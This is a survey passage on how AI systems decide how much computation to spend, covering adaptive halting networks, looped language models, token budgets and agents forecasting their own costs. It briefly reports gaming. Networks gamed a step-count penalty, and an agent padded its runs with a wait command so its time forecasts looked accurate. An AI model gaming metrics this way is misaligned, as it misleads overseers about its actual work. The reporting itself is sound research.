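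Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis with 1.2 to spend recommends the digit and promises 0.9. It wins the auction, but the digit is 0, so it loses the 0.9 and has 0.3 left. In the next round, it can't outbid a hypothesis that recommends the safe 0.6. Small allowances eventually give it enough money to be tested again. The total allowance for each round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less on average to bad hypotheses. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount over time, so none is excluded for good.

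If the agent can't predict the digits better than by guessing, it learns to value them at 0.5. It then chooses the digit when the safe option's reward is below 0.5, and the safe option when that reward is above 0.5. This answers part of Savage's problem about betting on π, since the agent can learn sensible odds without knowing the digits. More generally, if one of the hypotheses can identify, for each decision, an option with at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts.

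The auction chooses among ways of deciding without first deliberating about how to choose, so it doesn't start the regress, but it does take time. If the hypotheses include all those that run within a given time limit, the agent needs slightly more time than that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases, so the agent cannot be one of the hypotheses it evaluates.

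The guarantee also applies only in the limit, so an agent could choose badly for its first million decisions and still count as rational. Bounded optimality is stricter, since it requires the best program for a particular machine, but such programs are generally hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

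Their theory limits computing time but does not deduct its value from the agent's rewards. Suppose one hypothesis takes a second to compute and yields a reward of 0.80 per decision, while another takes an hour and yields 0.81. If both are within the time limit, the agent will learn to get at least 0.81 per decision, even if the extra time is worth far more than 0.01. To make the agent take that time into account, a designer would have to subtract its value from the rewards.

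## Neural networks that learn when to stop computing

Designers of neural networks often penalize computation during training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. If the loss also includes a penalty for each step of computation, the network can learn to stop when further steps would not improve the output enough to outweigh the penalty.

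*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the method. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to an internal state, so it can easily run for more steps on some inputs than on others. Before this paper, the designer had to set the number of steps in advance.

### The halting unit

At each step the network updates its state and produces a provisional output. Graves adds a halting unit, which calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the state. The network keeps a running sum of these halting values and stops when the sum reaches 0.99. It then does the following:

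1. It gives each step except the last a weight equal to its halting value.
2. It gives the last step the remainder, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier halting values.
3. It outputs the weighted average of the provisional outputs.

The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the remainder. Training minimizes

prediction error + τ × ponder cost

where τ is the price of a step. Suppose a network has to say whether a list contains an odd number of ones, and it does.

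| Step | Halting value | Running sum | Weight | Provisional probability of "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The network stops after three steps and gives "odd" a probability of 0.08 + 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.70. The prediction error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.357. The ponder cost is 3.3. Weighted by 0.01, it brings the total loss to 0.357 + 0.033 = 0.390.

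Training works by small adjustments, but the number of steps changes in jumps, so the ponder cost also includes the remainder. If an adjustment raises the second halting value from 0.5 to 0.6, the remainder falls to 0.2, which lowers the ponder cost by 0.1. But the better third answer now has less weight, so the probability of "odd" falls to 0.68 and the error rises by 0.029. The adjustment therefore lowers the total loss only if τ is above about 0.29. When τ is 0.01, training lowers the second halting value. When τ is high enough, training keeps raising the value until, at 0.79, the running sum reaches 0.99 and the network stops after two steps.

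Training therefore weighs the benefit of a step against the computation it requires, and the halting unit's weights store the result. After training, the network needs only one small calculation per step to decide whether to stop. Graves used a 128-unit network for this task. Updating its state takes at least 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications, and the halting unit adds 128, less than 1 per cent more. As with Hansen and Zilberstein's policy table, this adds no higher level of deliberation.

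This works only if the penalty matches the computation the network actually does. Graves also tried penalizing the average number of steps, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping, but the networks learned to keep the penalty low while running many steps. For example, a network could set its first halting value to 0.98, keep the next eight at zero and stop at the tenth step. The average is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 steps, although the network ran ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks made their last outputs so large that they dominated the weighted average of the outputs.

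### Choosing the price

Graves calls the networks "quite sensitive" to the time penalty τ and found no obvious way to choose it. He trained 20 networks at each of many values of τ, mostly between 0.0001 and 1. On lists of 64 numbers, networks without extra steps got the odd-or-even question wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. With τ at 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent. On a series of logic problems, networks made almost no errors with τ up to 0.01, but at higher values they learned to stop after a single step. On addition, every value worked.

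A network may solve its task but use more computation than the solution is worth. In a sorting task, extra steps cut the error rate from about 12 to 6 per cent but took roughly nine times as much computation. If the monetary costs of errors and computing time were known, the designer could calculate τ from them.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaces the penalty on computation with a guess about how many steps the network will need. It treats each halting value as the probability that the network stops at that step if it has not stopped already. With the values in the table above, the network stops after the first step with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after the third with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The remaining 0.16 is for later steps. The network picks its stopping step at random with these probabilities and outputs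 the answer from that step, not an average across steps.

Training minimizes

Σ pₙ Lₙ + β Σ pₙ log (pₙ/qₙ)

where pₙ is the probability of stopping at step n and Lₙ is the prediction error there. The second sum has the same form as the cost of deliberation in Ortega and colleagues' theory. It measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, qₙ, which the designer chooses. In this prior the chance of stopping is the same number λ at every step, so the average number of steps is 1/λ.

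λ is easier to set than τ. With λ at 0.1, the prior averages ten steps, but the networks learned to use about three on the odd-or-even task. Banino and colleagues tried ten values of λ, and training failed only at 0.9, where the prior averages roughly one step. With Graves's method, only a few values of τ worked, and even then the results varied widely with the network's random starting weights.

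Expanding the formula shows that the prior still penalizes computation, since each extra step adds, on average, −β ln(1 − λ) to the loss. With β at 0.01, as in these experiments, this penalty is 0.001 when λ is 0.1 and 0.023 when λ is 0.9. Banino and colleagues tested Graves's method with penalties from 0.0002 to 0.02, which covers most of the same range, so a better choice of penalty probably does not explain the improvement. More likely, the improvement comes from the rest of the second sum, which rewards the network for spreading its stopping probabilities, so it keeps trying different numbers of steps during training.

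On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet was about as accurate as a similar network using Graves's method, but took 1,658 steps instead of 10,161. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found PonderNet's kind of training less reliable on binary addition, where it was sensitive to the order of the examples and often collapsed to a nearly deterministic stopping rule. Steps with a high stopping probability count more in the loss, so the network is trained most on the steps where it already tends to stop. Networks that learned when to halt by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, were more accurate and more consistent.

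### Looped language models

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually does the same amount of computation for each. A looped model can pass a token through the same layers several times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and up to four loops. After each loop, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping. The model stops when the accumulated probability passes a threshold, which the user can change without retraining the model.

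Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the rest of the model, using a prior that gives all four loops the same probability. Without a prior, training tends to push every exit to the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they get more weight in the loss, which improves them further. In the second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to give this probability of continuing:

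1/(1 + e^(−50(I − 0.005)))

Here I is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't. The 0.005 acts as a penalty for each loop. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, while no improvement gives 0.44. The user's threshold determines whether 0.44 is low enough to stop. The gate evaluates one loop at a time, so like a myopic estimate it may stop too early.

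On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the smaller model scored about 66 per cent with an average of 2.5 loops and 67 per cent with four. Without the second stage of training, it scored about 64 per cent with an average of 2.5 loops.

At first, the model's ability to stop early saved no computing when it generated text. At each loop, a token uses the results stored at the same loop for all earlier tokens. If an earlier token stopped after two loops, a later token that reached the fourth would have no result from it to use. Ouro's code therefore ran all four loops for every token, as Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. They let later tokens use the last result stored for each earlier token, which cut computing and memory by up to 30 per cent. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for a version of the larger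 model trained to reason in writing.

| Loops per token | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 48.9% |
| 2.24 on average, chosen by the gate | 58.4% |
| 2.83 on average, chosen by the gate | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 61.8% |
| Always 4 | 62.1% |

The gate is very useful when the model can run only slightly more than two loops on average. But at an average of 2.83 loops, most of the saving can be had by running three loops every time. Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens exited after the second or third loop, however difficult they were, and usually after the same loop as the previous token. They attribute this to the prior, which pushes every token towards the same distribution of exits. When they applied the prior to the average over all tokens instead, small test models learned to stop early on commas and spaces and run longer on other tokens. They could not afford to repeat this with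 a large model.

A trained gate may not be necessary. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared Ouro's gate with simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident enough or when its internal state has almost stopped changing. On four multiple-choice tests, the gate made the smaller model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. But in twelve comparisons, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven.

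Popescu and colleagues also trained small networks on arithmetic. With fixed weights for the errors at each loop and a simple confidence rule for stopping, a network reached 98 per cent accuracy in 1.5 loops on average. Networks with the same prior and a learned gate never reached 98 per cent. A new gate worked well when they added it to the first network after training, so the failure came from training the gate and network together, not from the gate being too simple. In joint training, the gate's probabilities also determine how much the error at each loop counts, so learning when to stop interferes with learning to give good answers early.

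Some newer systems do separate the two. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains a single halting layer after freezing the rest of the model, and requires at least two loops so that the layer cannot learn to always stop after one. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) adds a gate that predicts an exit one loop ahead, which gives the computer time to schedule other work. This gate was about as accurate as Ouro's own, although the minimum of two loops still limits how much computation it saves.

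### Small networks for puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network that solves Sudokus and mazes by repeatedly revising a complete answer. After each round, the network estimates the chance that its current answer is right and the chance of a right answer if it continues and stops at the best later round. It stops when the first chance is higher.

This is close to an explicit value of computation, but it subtracts nothing for the computation used. If the chance of being right is 0.90 now and 0.91 after further rounds, the network continues, however much computation they take. In the original experiments on Sudoku, halting used far fewer rounds on average than running a fixed number and was almost as accurate. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the published program almost always ignored the halting values in tests and ran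 the maximum number of rounds, which also gave the best results. Halting still saves time in training, because a new puzzle can replace one the network has finished.

The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), estimates only whether its current answer is completely right. It drops the older halting method's estimate of the value of continuing, which required a second run of the network at every training step. The model solved 87.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, against 86.1 per cent with the older method, so the second run brought no benefit. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) gives the rule for using the model, which is to stop when the estimate favours "right" or after 16 rounds. The estimate takes little computation because it uses only one position of the network's internal answer, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

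But a low chance of being right does not mean that another round is worth running. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports that the network sometimes gets stuck on a wrong answer. If it correctly predicts that the answer is wrong, it runs all 16 rounds, even though none of them helps. It would stop earlier if it based the decision on an estimate of the value of further computation.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

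Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token takes time and money. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward that follows the formula for the value of computation:

log P(right answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(right answer, given the question) − γ × number of tokens

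They set γ, the penalty per token, to 0.1. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The reward is then positive only if the reasoning takes fewer than 14 tokens.

The trained models nevertheless wrote about 150 tokens on average. This is possible because De Sabbata and colleagues compared pieces of reasoning with one another. The model wrote four for each question, and they trained it to imitate those with above-average rewards. In the example, 100 tokens of reasoning would have a reward of −8.6, but the model would still be trained to imitate them if the other three attempts were worse. The method therefore favours efficient reasoning without requiring that its benefit exceed the penalty for its length.

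The tasks covered school science, common sense, mathematical word problems and logical deduction. The table compares the method with STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning, regardless of that reasoning's length, whenever the answer is correct. The scores are rescaled accuracies averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Llama 3B score | Tokens | Llama 8B score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
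| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

With the new method, the two models used 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens than with STaR. Their scores were slightly higher, but the differences were within the margin of error. The smaller model also varied the length of its output by question more than it did with STaR, writing about half as much on questions that it could answer without reasoning as on the rest.

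*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that estimates the cost of a problem before solving it. In one example, three problems share a budget of 512 tokens, and the model skips a complex geometry problem to solve two simpler ones. If the geometry problem needed 450 tokens and the others 200 each, starting with it would leave 62 tokens, and the model would solve one problem instead of two. In another example, the model shortens its reasoning and still gets the right answer. In a third, it fails because it underestimates the cost. An estimate made in advance cannot reflect what the model discovers while solving the problem. Hansen and Zilberstein's agent could correct such a mistake by checking its progress.

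Developers also limit reasoning without meaning to teach models to use less of it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model typically gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To save money, developers cap the length of attempts, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer gets 0. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested models trained in this way with several token budgets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, before and after training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

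| Token budget in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens, the same model gained 34.8 points at that budget but lost 30.2 at 64,000. Two other models showed the same pattern. After training, the models hardly used the extra tokens. With 64,000 available, Qwen's average use fell from about 27,000 tokens to 5,000 or 6,000, depending on the training cap.

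Stopping early did not fully explain the model's lower scores at large budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted the final answers of the model trained with the smaller cap, added "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times, but its AIME score at 64,000 tokens did not improve. Training on easier problems, which fit within the cap more often, reduced the loss at 64,000 tokens from 22.3 points to 6.8, but also reduced the gain at 8,000 from 41.3 points to 11.6. No change they tried kept both the full gain and the original model's performance at large budgets.

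The shorter reasoning can still save many tokens with little loss in score. On a set of programming problems with a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored 1 point lower than the original and used about 8,000 tokens on average instead of 38,000.

### Estimates and habits

These systems might estimate what more computing is worth, or they might have learned a habit of using certain amounts of computing for certain kinds of input. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, observe that De Sabbata and colleagues' method makes better use of existing reasoning abilities and adds no new metacognitive component. A habit can therefore account for its results. On problems like those in training, a good habit and a good estimate lead to the same behaviour, and by Weatherson's standard either can be rational. They can lead to different behaviour when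 conditions change.

One way to test whether a model estimates the benefit of computing or has only learned a habit is to change the penalty for computing. A model that estimates the benefit can compare it with the new penalty, while a habit still reflects the old one. The models trained with a cap failed this test because they kept writing short answers when tokens were plentiful. Zavidnyi and colleagues also report that models largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt unless their training included such statements. Ouro's threshold lets a user adjust the average number of loops, but then it is the user rather than the model who responds to the new penalty.

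Another test uses hard problems that more computing would not help solve. When Graves trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia's files, they computed for longer at the spaces between words, but not on random identification numbers, which were very hard to predict and which extra steps could not have made easier. This suggests that the networks responded to the benefit of computing and not just to difficulty. But they had seen many such numbers in training, so they could also have learned a habit of not computing for longer on them.

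Unfamiliar problems are a more informative test. Banino and colleagues trained networks on odd-or-even problems with up to 48 numbers and tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet increased its steps from about three to five and was almost perfectly accurate, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet had therefore not just memorized a number of steps for each length, but it could still have learned a rule of computing for longer on longer lists that happens to extend well.

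A gate should also do better than chance at choosing which problems get more computing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared Ouro's gate, averaged over each question, with assigning the same set of loop counts to the questions at random. The gate did better in only one comparison, solving 88 per cent of 50 questions against 86.1 per cent, a difference of about one question. Zhu and colleagues had found a clearer advantage, but they compared the gate with giving every token the same number of loops, so some of that advantage may have come from varying the number of loops rather than from the gate's choice of which tokens got more.

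A stronger experiment would combine these tests. Researchers could choose problems that a model is equally likely to get right at first, but only some of which benefit from more computation, and then vary the penalty for computation without retraining. If the model estimates the value of computation, it should compute longer on the problems that benefit and, as the penalty rises, cut back first where computation helps least. A model with a fixed stopping rule would compute the same amount whatever the penalty.

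## How well AI agents forecast their own spending

Researchers have tested more directly whether models can estimate the cost of their own computing by asking them. They did this with AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor.

A user can keep an agent within its budget without any forecast by cutting it off at a limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a framework that does this for tokens, time and money. Its example is a research system with no limits, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A limit would have stopped them, but it can also cut off a run that is one step from success, and it lets a hopeless run use up the whole budget. To avoid both problems, the agent needs to forecast how much more it will take to finish.

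An agent's spending depends on its own decisions, and forecasting that spending can change them. Suppose an agent has 12,000 tokens left and can finish its task thoroughly using 15,000 or quickly using 8,000. It works thoroughly unless it expects to run out. If it forecasts 15,000, it switches to the quick method and uses 8,000. If it forecasts 8,000, it sees no reason to switch, so it works thoroughly and runs out. Neither forecast comes true. The agent can avoid this problem by forecasting each method separately.

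Forecasting also uses tokens from the budget. If ten steps of 1,000 tokens remain and the agent uses 100 tokens on a new forecast before each, it needs 11,000 tokens rather than 10,000. Including later forecasts in the estimate is easy if they all use the same number of tokens, but when a model reasons before it answers, the length of that reasoning isn't known in advance.

### Forecasts from recorded runs

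Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish an internal budget, such as the tokens a model generates, from an external budget, such as the money or time its actions use up. They tested forecasts of both in four steps:

1. Let the agent do the task with no budget limit, and record the run.
2. For every turn except the last, show the same model the record up to that point, with a summary of what it has used so far.
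3. Ask for a lower and an upper limit on the remaining cost, or the answer "impossible" if the agent can't finish within a given budget.
4. Compare the answer with what happened in the rest of the run.

An interval scores points only if it contains the true remaining cost, and narrower intervals score more. If the true cost is 1,000 tokens, an interval from 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, and one from 500 to 1,500 is so wide that it scores nothing.

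Lin and colleagues had agents make forecasts from replays of recorded runs, because forecasting during a live run would mix the tokens used for the task with those used for self-assessment. Replaying avoids both difficulties described above, since the forecast can't change the run and the tokens it uses aren't counted in the total. The experiment therefore measures how accurate the forecasts are, but not whether an agent that spends tokens on them ends up better off.

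The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Three of the tasks had internal budgets: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a question-answering task called Search-R1, and SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates a firm with limits on money, time and storage space.

Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting (correlation about 0.35). This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper gives it for interval accuracy in one place and for feasibility judgements in another. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly (75.8 per cent), but its intervals contained the true cost only 23.1 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

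In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the forecasts could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if each run stopped the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results varied widely by task.

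| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | Wrong "impossible" answers, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 of 1,677 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 of 2,843 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 of 6,399 |

The Warehouse task accounts for the largest savings and for 97 per cent of the wrong answers. It has no natural definition of success, so the researchers set targets that half the runs could reach. The overall averages therefore depend partly on how they designed this one task. The savings also exclude the tokens that the forecasts would use.

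Training improved judgements of feasibility more than estimates of cost. Training on worked examples from Sokoban raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at judging feasibility from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its intervals contained the true cost 10.5 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after further training by reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the model to allow 1,000 tokens either side, its intervals contained the true cost about nine times in ten, but an interval 2,000 tokens wide is of little use when the whole budget is 2,500. Models trained on one task also kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score when tested on another.

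### The cost of coding tasks

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks before starting. The agent could look through the code and run commands, but had to give an estimate instead of fixing the problem. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use.

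Some of this error is unavoidable, because the same task doesn't always take the same number of tokens. Across an agent's four runs at a task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times the lowest. Even a perfect forecast of the average would often be far off for a single run.

The cost of forecasting varied even more than its accuracy. With GPT-5.2, a forecast cost less than 6 per cent as much as the task itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest correlation, it cost 32 per cent as much. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task.

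Input tokens were especially hard to forecast, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If it opens a 5,000-token file with 40 steps to go, the file adds 200,000 tokens to the total. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that accounts for this effect by predicting how many steps remain and how much each part of the run will add to the conversation. It updates the forecast after every step. The program is a small statistical model trained on past runs, so it needs no extra calls to the language model. Its forecasts for a whole run take about 33 milliseconds in total, while a typical run takes about two minutes.

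Before the run started, this program's forecasts were only slightly better than the agent's own. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, the program's average error was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the agent. During the run, the program's error was 80,000 tokens and the agent's was 126,000. The program's intervals were also more reliable, though about twice as wide. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the program's starting intervals, which were meant to contain the true total 90 per cent of the time, did so 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the agents' intervals.

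In a replay of 288 runs, stopping rules based on these forecasts used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed limit while letting as many runs reach their end. That figure includes the tokens used for forecasting. A run can reach its end without solving the task, however. The program needs past runs to learn from. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its errors during the run were 47 per cent larger than those of the agent's own forecasts, and it took 20 example tasks to make them 15 per cent smaller.

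### Newer models and live forecasts

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed the agents in separate runs.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
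| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

These errors are in the opposite direction from those in the token studies. Newer models may be less optimistic, but time also differs from tokens because it depends on how fast the provider's computers run. None of these studies asked the same agents to forecast both time and tokens on the same tasks, so the cause is unclear.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at keeping to a set time than at predicting how long it would take. When it was asked to work for a set period, 63 per cent of its runs ended within 5 per cent of that period. But in 14 of 158 runs examined, it seemed to finish early and then ran a command to wait. An agent can make a forecast of its own spending accurate by wasting what is left of its budget, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it manages the budget well.

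Live forecasting makes this possible for tokens too. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent has to state before each step how many tokens the step will use. It must then keep to that number, which makes the number as much a commitment as a forecast. After each step, it learns how many tokens it actually used. All of its reasoning counts towards the budget, including any reasoning about what number to state, so this design counts the tokens used in forecasting, which the replays leave out.

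### From forecasts to decisions

A cost forecast is of little use without an estimate of the chance of success, and agents are optimistic about that too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77 per cent but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. More recent open models are also overconfident, to varying degrees. On one set of tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

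In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. This suggests correcting the estimates and leaving the decision to the model. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) take this approach in *Calibrate-Then-Act*.

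Their simplest problem has several boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. Suppose there are three boxes, with chances 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of holding the prize. If γ is 0.9, guessing at once averages 0.6, while checking the boxes in order until the agent knows where the prize is averages 0.864. If γ is 0.5, the best plan that starts with a check is to check one box and then guess. It averages only 0.45, so the agent should guess at once.

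An agent should guess whenever the likeliest box has a chance above γ, because after a check it can't get more than γ. Ding and colleagues have it check the likeliest box in every other case, but guessing is sometimes better. With chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a γ of 0.5, guessing is worth 0.4 and checking first is worth 0.35.

They then let a model answer factual questions from memory or search for information first. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of a correct answer after the search, multiplied by γ, is higher than the chance of a correct answer from memory. The model's stated confidence in answering from memory was off by about 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting it to fit the model's record on earlier questions cut the error to about 3 points. Agents that received such estimates were better at weighing accuracy against further searches and tests, including after reinforcement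 learning. The discount applies to searches and tests, but not to the tokens the agent uses to state its confidence or to think about the choice.

### When a forecast pays for itself

If an agent stops whenever it forecasts failure, its average gain per run is

f × S − (1 − f) × a × L − c

where f is the share of runs that would fail, S is the average saving on those runs, a is the share of successful runs that the agent abandons by mistake, L is the loss from abandoning one, and c is the price of all the forecasts in a run.

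Suppose a run costs 100, stopping a failing run saves half of that, and the agent abandons 3 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. Abandoning one of those loses a solved task worth 300 but saves the remaining 50 of the run's cost, so L is 250. If 30 per cent of runs would fail, the gain is 15 − 5.25 − c, which is positive if the forecasts cost less than 9.75 in total. The table shows how often runs must fail for forecasts to break even at other prices.

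| Price of the forecasts, as a share of the run's cost | Failure rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 6% | 23% |
| 12% | 34% |
| 32% | 69% |
| More than 50% | Never |

Even free forecasts lose money if fewer than 13 per cent of runs would fail, because they also stop some runs that would have succeeded. An agent that makes a forecast at each of twelve turns pays 12 per cent even if each forecast costs only 1 per cent, so it may do better to forecast less often, as with any paid check of progress. The 6 and 32 per cent rows match what Bai and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those agents made their forecasts before starting, when stopping would save the whole cost of a failing run but there was less evidence to go on.

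Liang and colleagues give a simpler rule. Stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running costs saved is larger than the cost of monitoring, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successes lost. In the test mentioned earlier, their most accurate monitor, Claude Opus 5, saved 16 per cent of the running costs, but its checks added 44.9 per cent to them. In another test, monitoring 425 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs themselves. A group of small models trained on past runs monitored the same runs for $0.44, kept 99 per cent of the successes and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 per cent.

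Cost per solved task can be misleading if solved tasks are valuable. On a harder set of tasks, the small models lowered it by 24.2 per cent but lost 27.8 per cent of the successes. These figures imply that stopping cut total spending by about 45 per cent. It was therefore worthwhile only if a solved task was worth less than about 1.6 times its average cost without monitoring, and most people would want a higher return than that from running an agent.

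The calculation also depends on what the agent does after it stops. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 coding runs and tried to predict from the first 20,000 tokens which attempts at the same task would succeed. Their predictions were no better than chance. Early signs helped identify hard tasks, but an agent can partly judge difficulty from the task description before starting. In 216 of 224 simulated settings with a fixed total budget, continuing a run solved more tasks with fewer tokens than abandoning it and starting again. A forecast of failure is therefore more useful for deciding whether to give up on a task than for deciding whether to restart it.

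## Charging an agent's planning to its own budget

Besides forecasting its resource use, an AI agent has to review its results, think of what to try next and write instructions for each step. If none of this counts against its budget, the agent can plan without limit, and experimenters can't tell whether the planning helped enough to justify the resources it used. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent developed at Meta that draws on a single budget for both planning and work.

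### One allowance for planning and work

The agent has a controller, which decides what to compute next, and workers, which do the work it assigns. On reasoning problems, each worker is a single call to a language model. On programming tasks, a worker is a coding agent that may make many calls. The controller works in cycles of four stages:

1. Assess: it updates a short written account of what the workers have found so far.
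2. Propose: it lists things the workers could do next. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that expensive but promising ideas get onto the list.
3. Evaluate: it weighs these options against the remaining budget and chooses among them.
4. Dispatch: it writes each worker's instructions and selects the earlier results that the worker will see, or it submits an answer and stops.

If b(t) calls remain at the start of cycle t, and the controller uses c(t) calls and the workers w(t), the next cycle starts with

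b(t + 1) = b(t) − c(t) − w(t)

Suppose the agent is trying to prove a theorem and has 60 calls left. Its workers have produced a promising proof that relies on an unproved lemma. The controller uses one call to record this and another to list three options: check the lemma, repair the proof or try a new approach. It uses a third call to reread an earlier attempt and a fourth to decide that two workers should check the lemma while another tries a new approach. It uses a fifth to write their instructions. The three workers then use one call each, so the next cycle starts with 60 − 5 − 3 = 52 calls.

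The controller rates the value of each option as high, medium or low instead of calculating it with the formula for the value of a computation. That formula leaves out the work of evaluating the options, but here each evaluation uses up calls that workers could have made.

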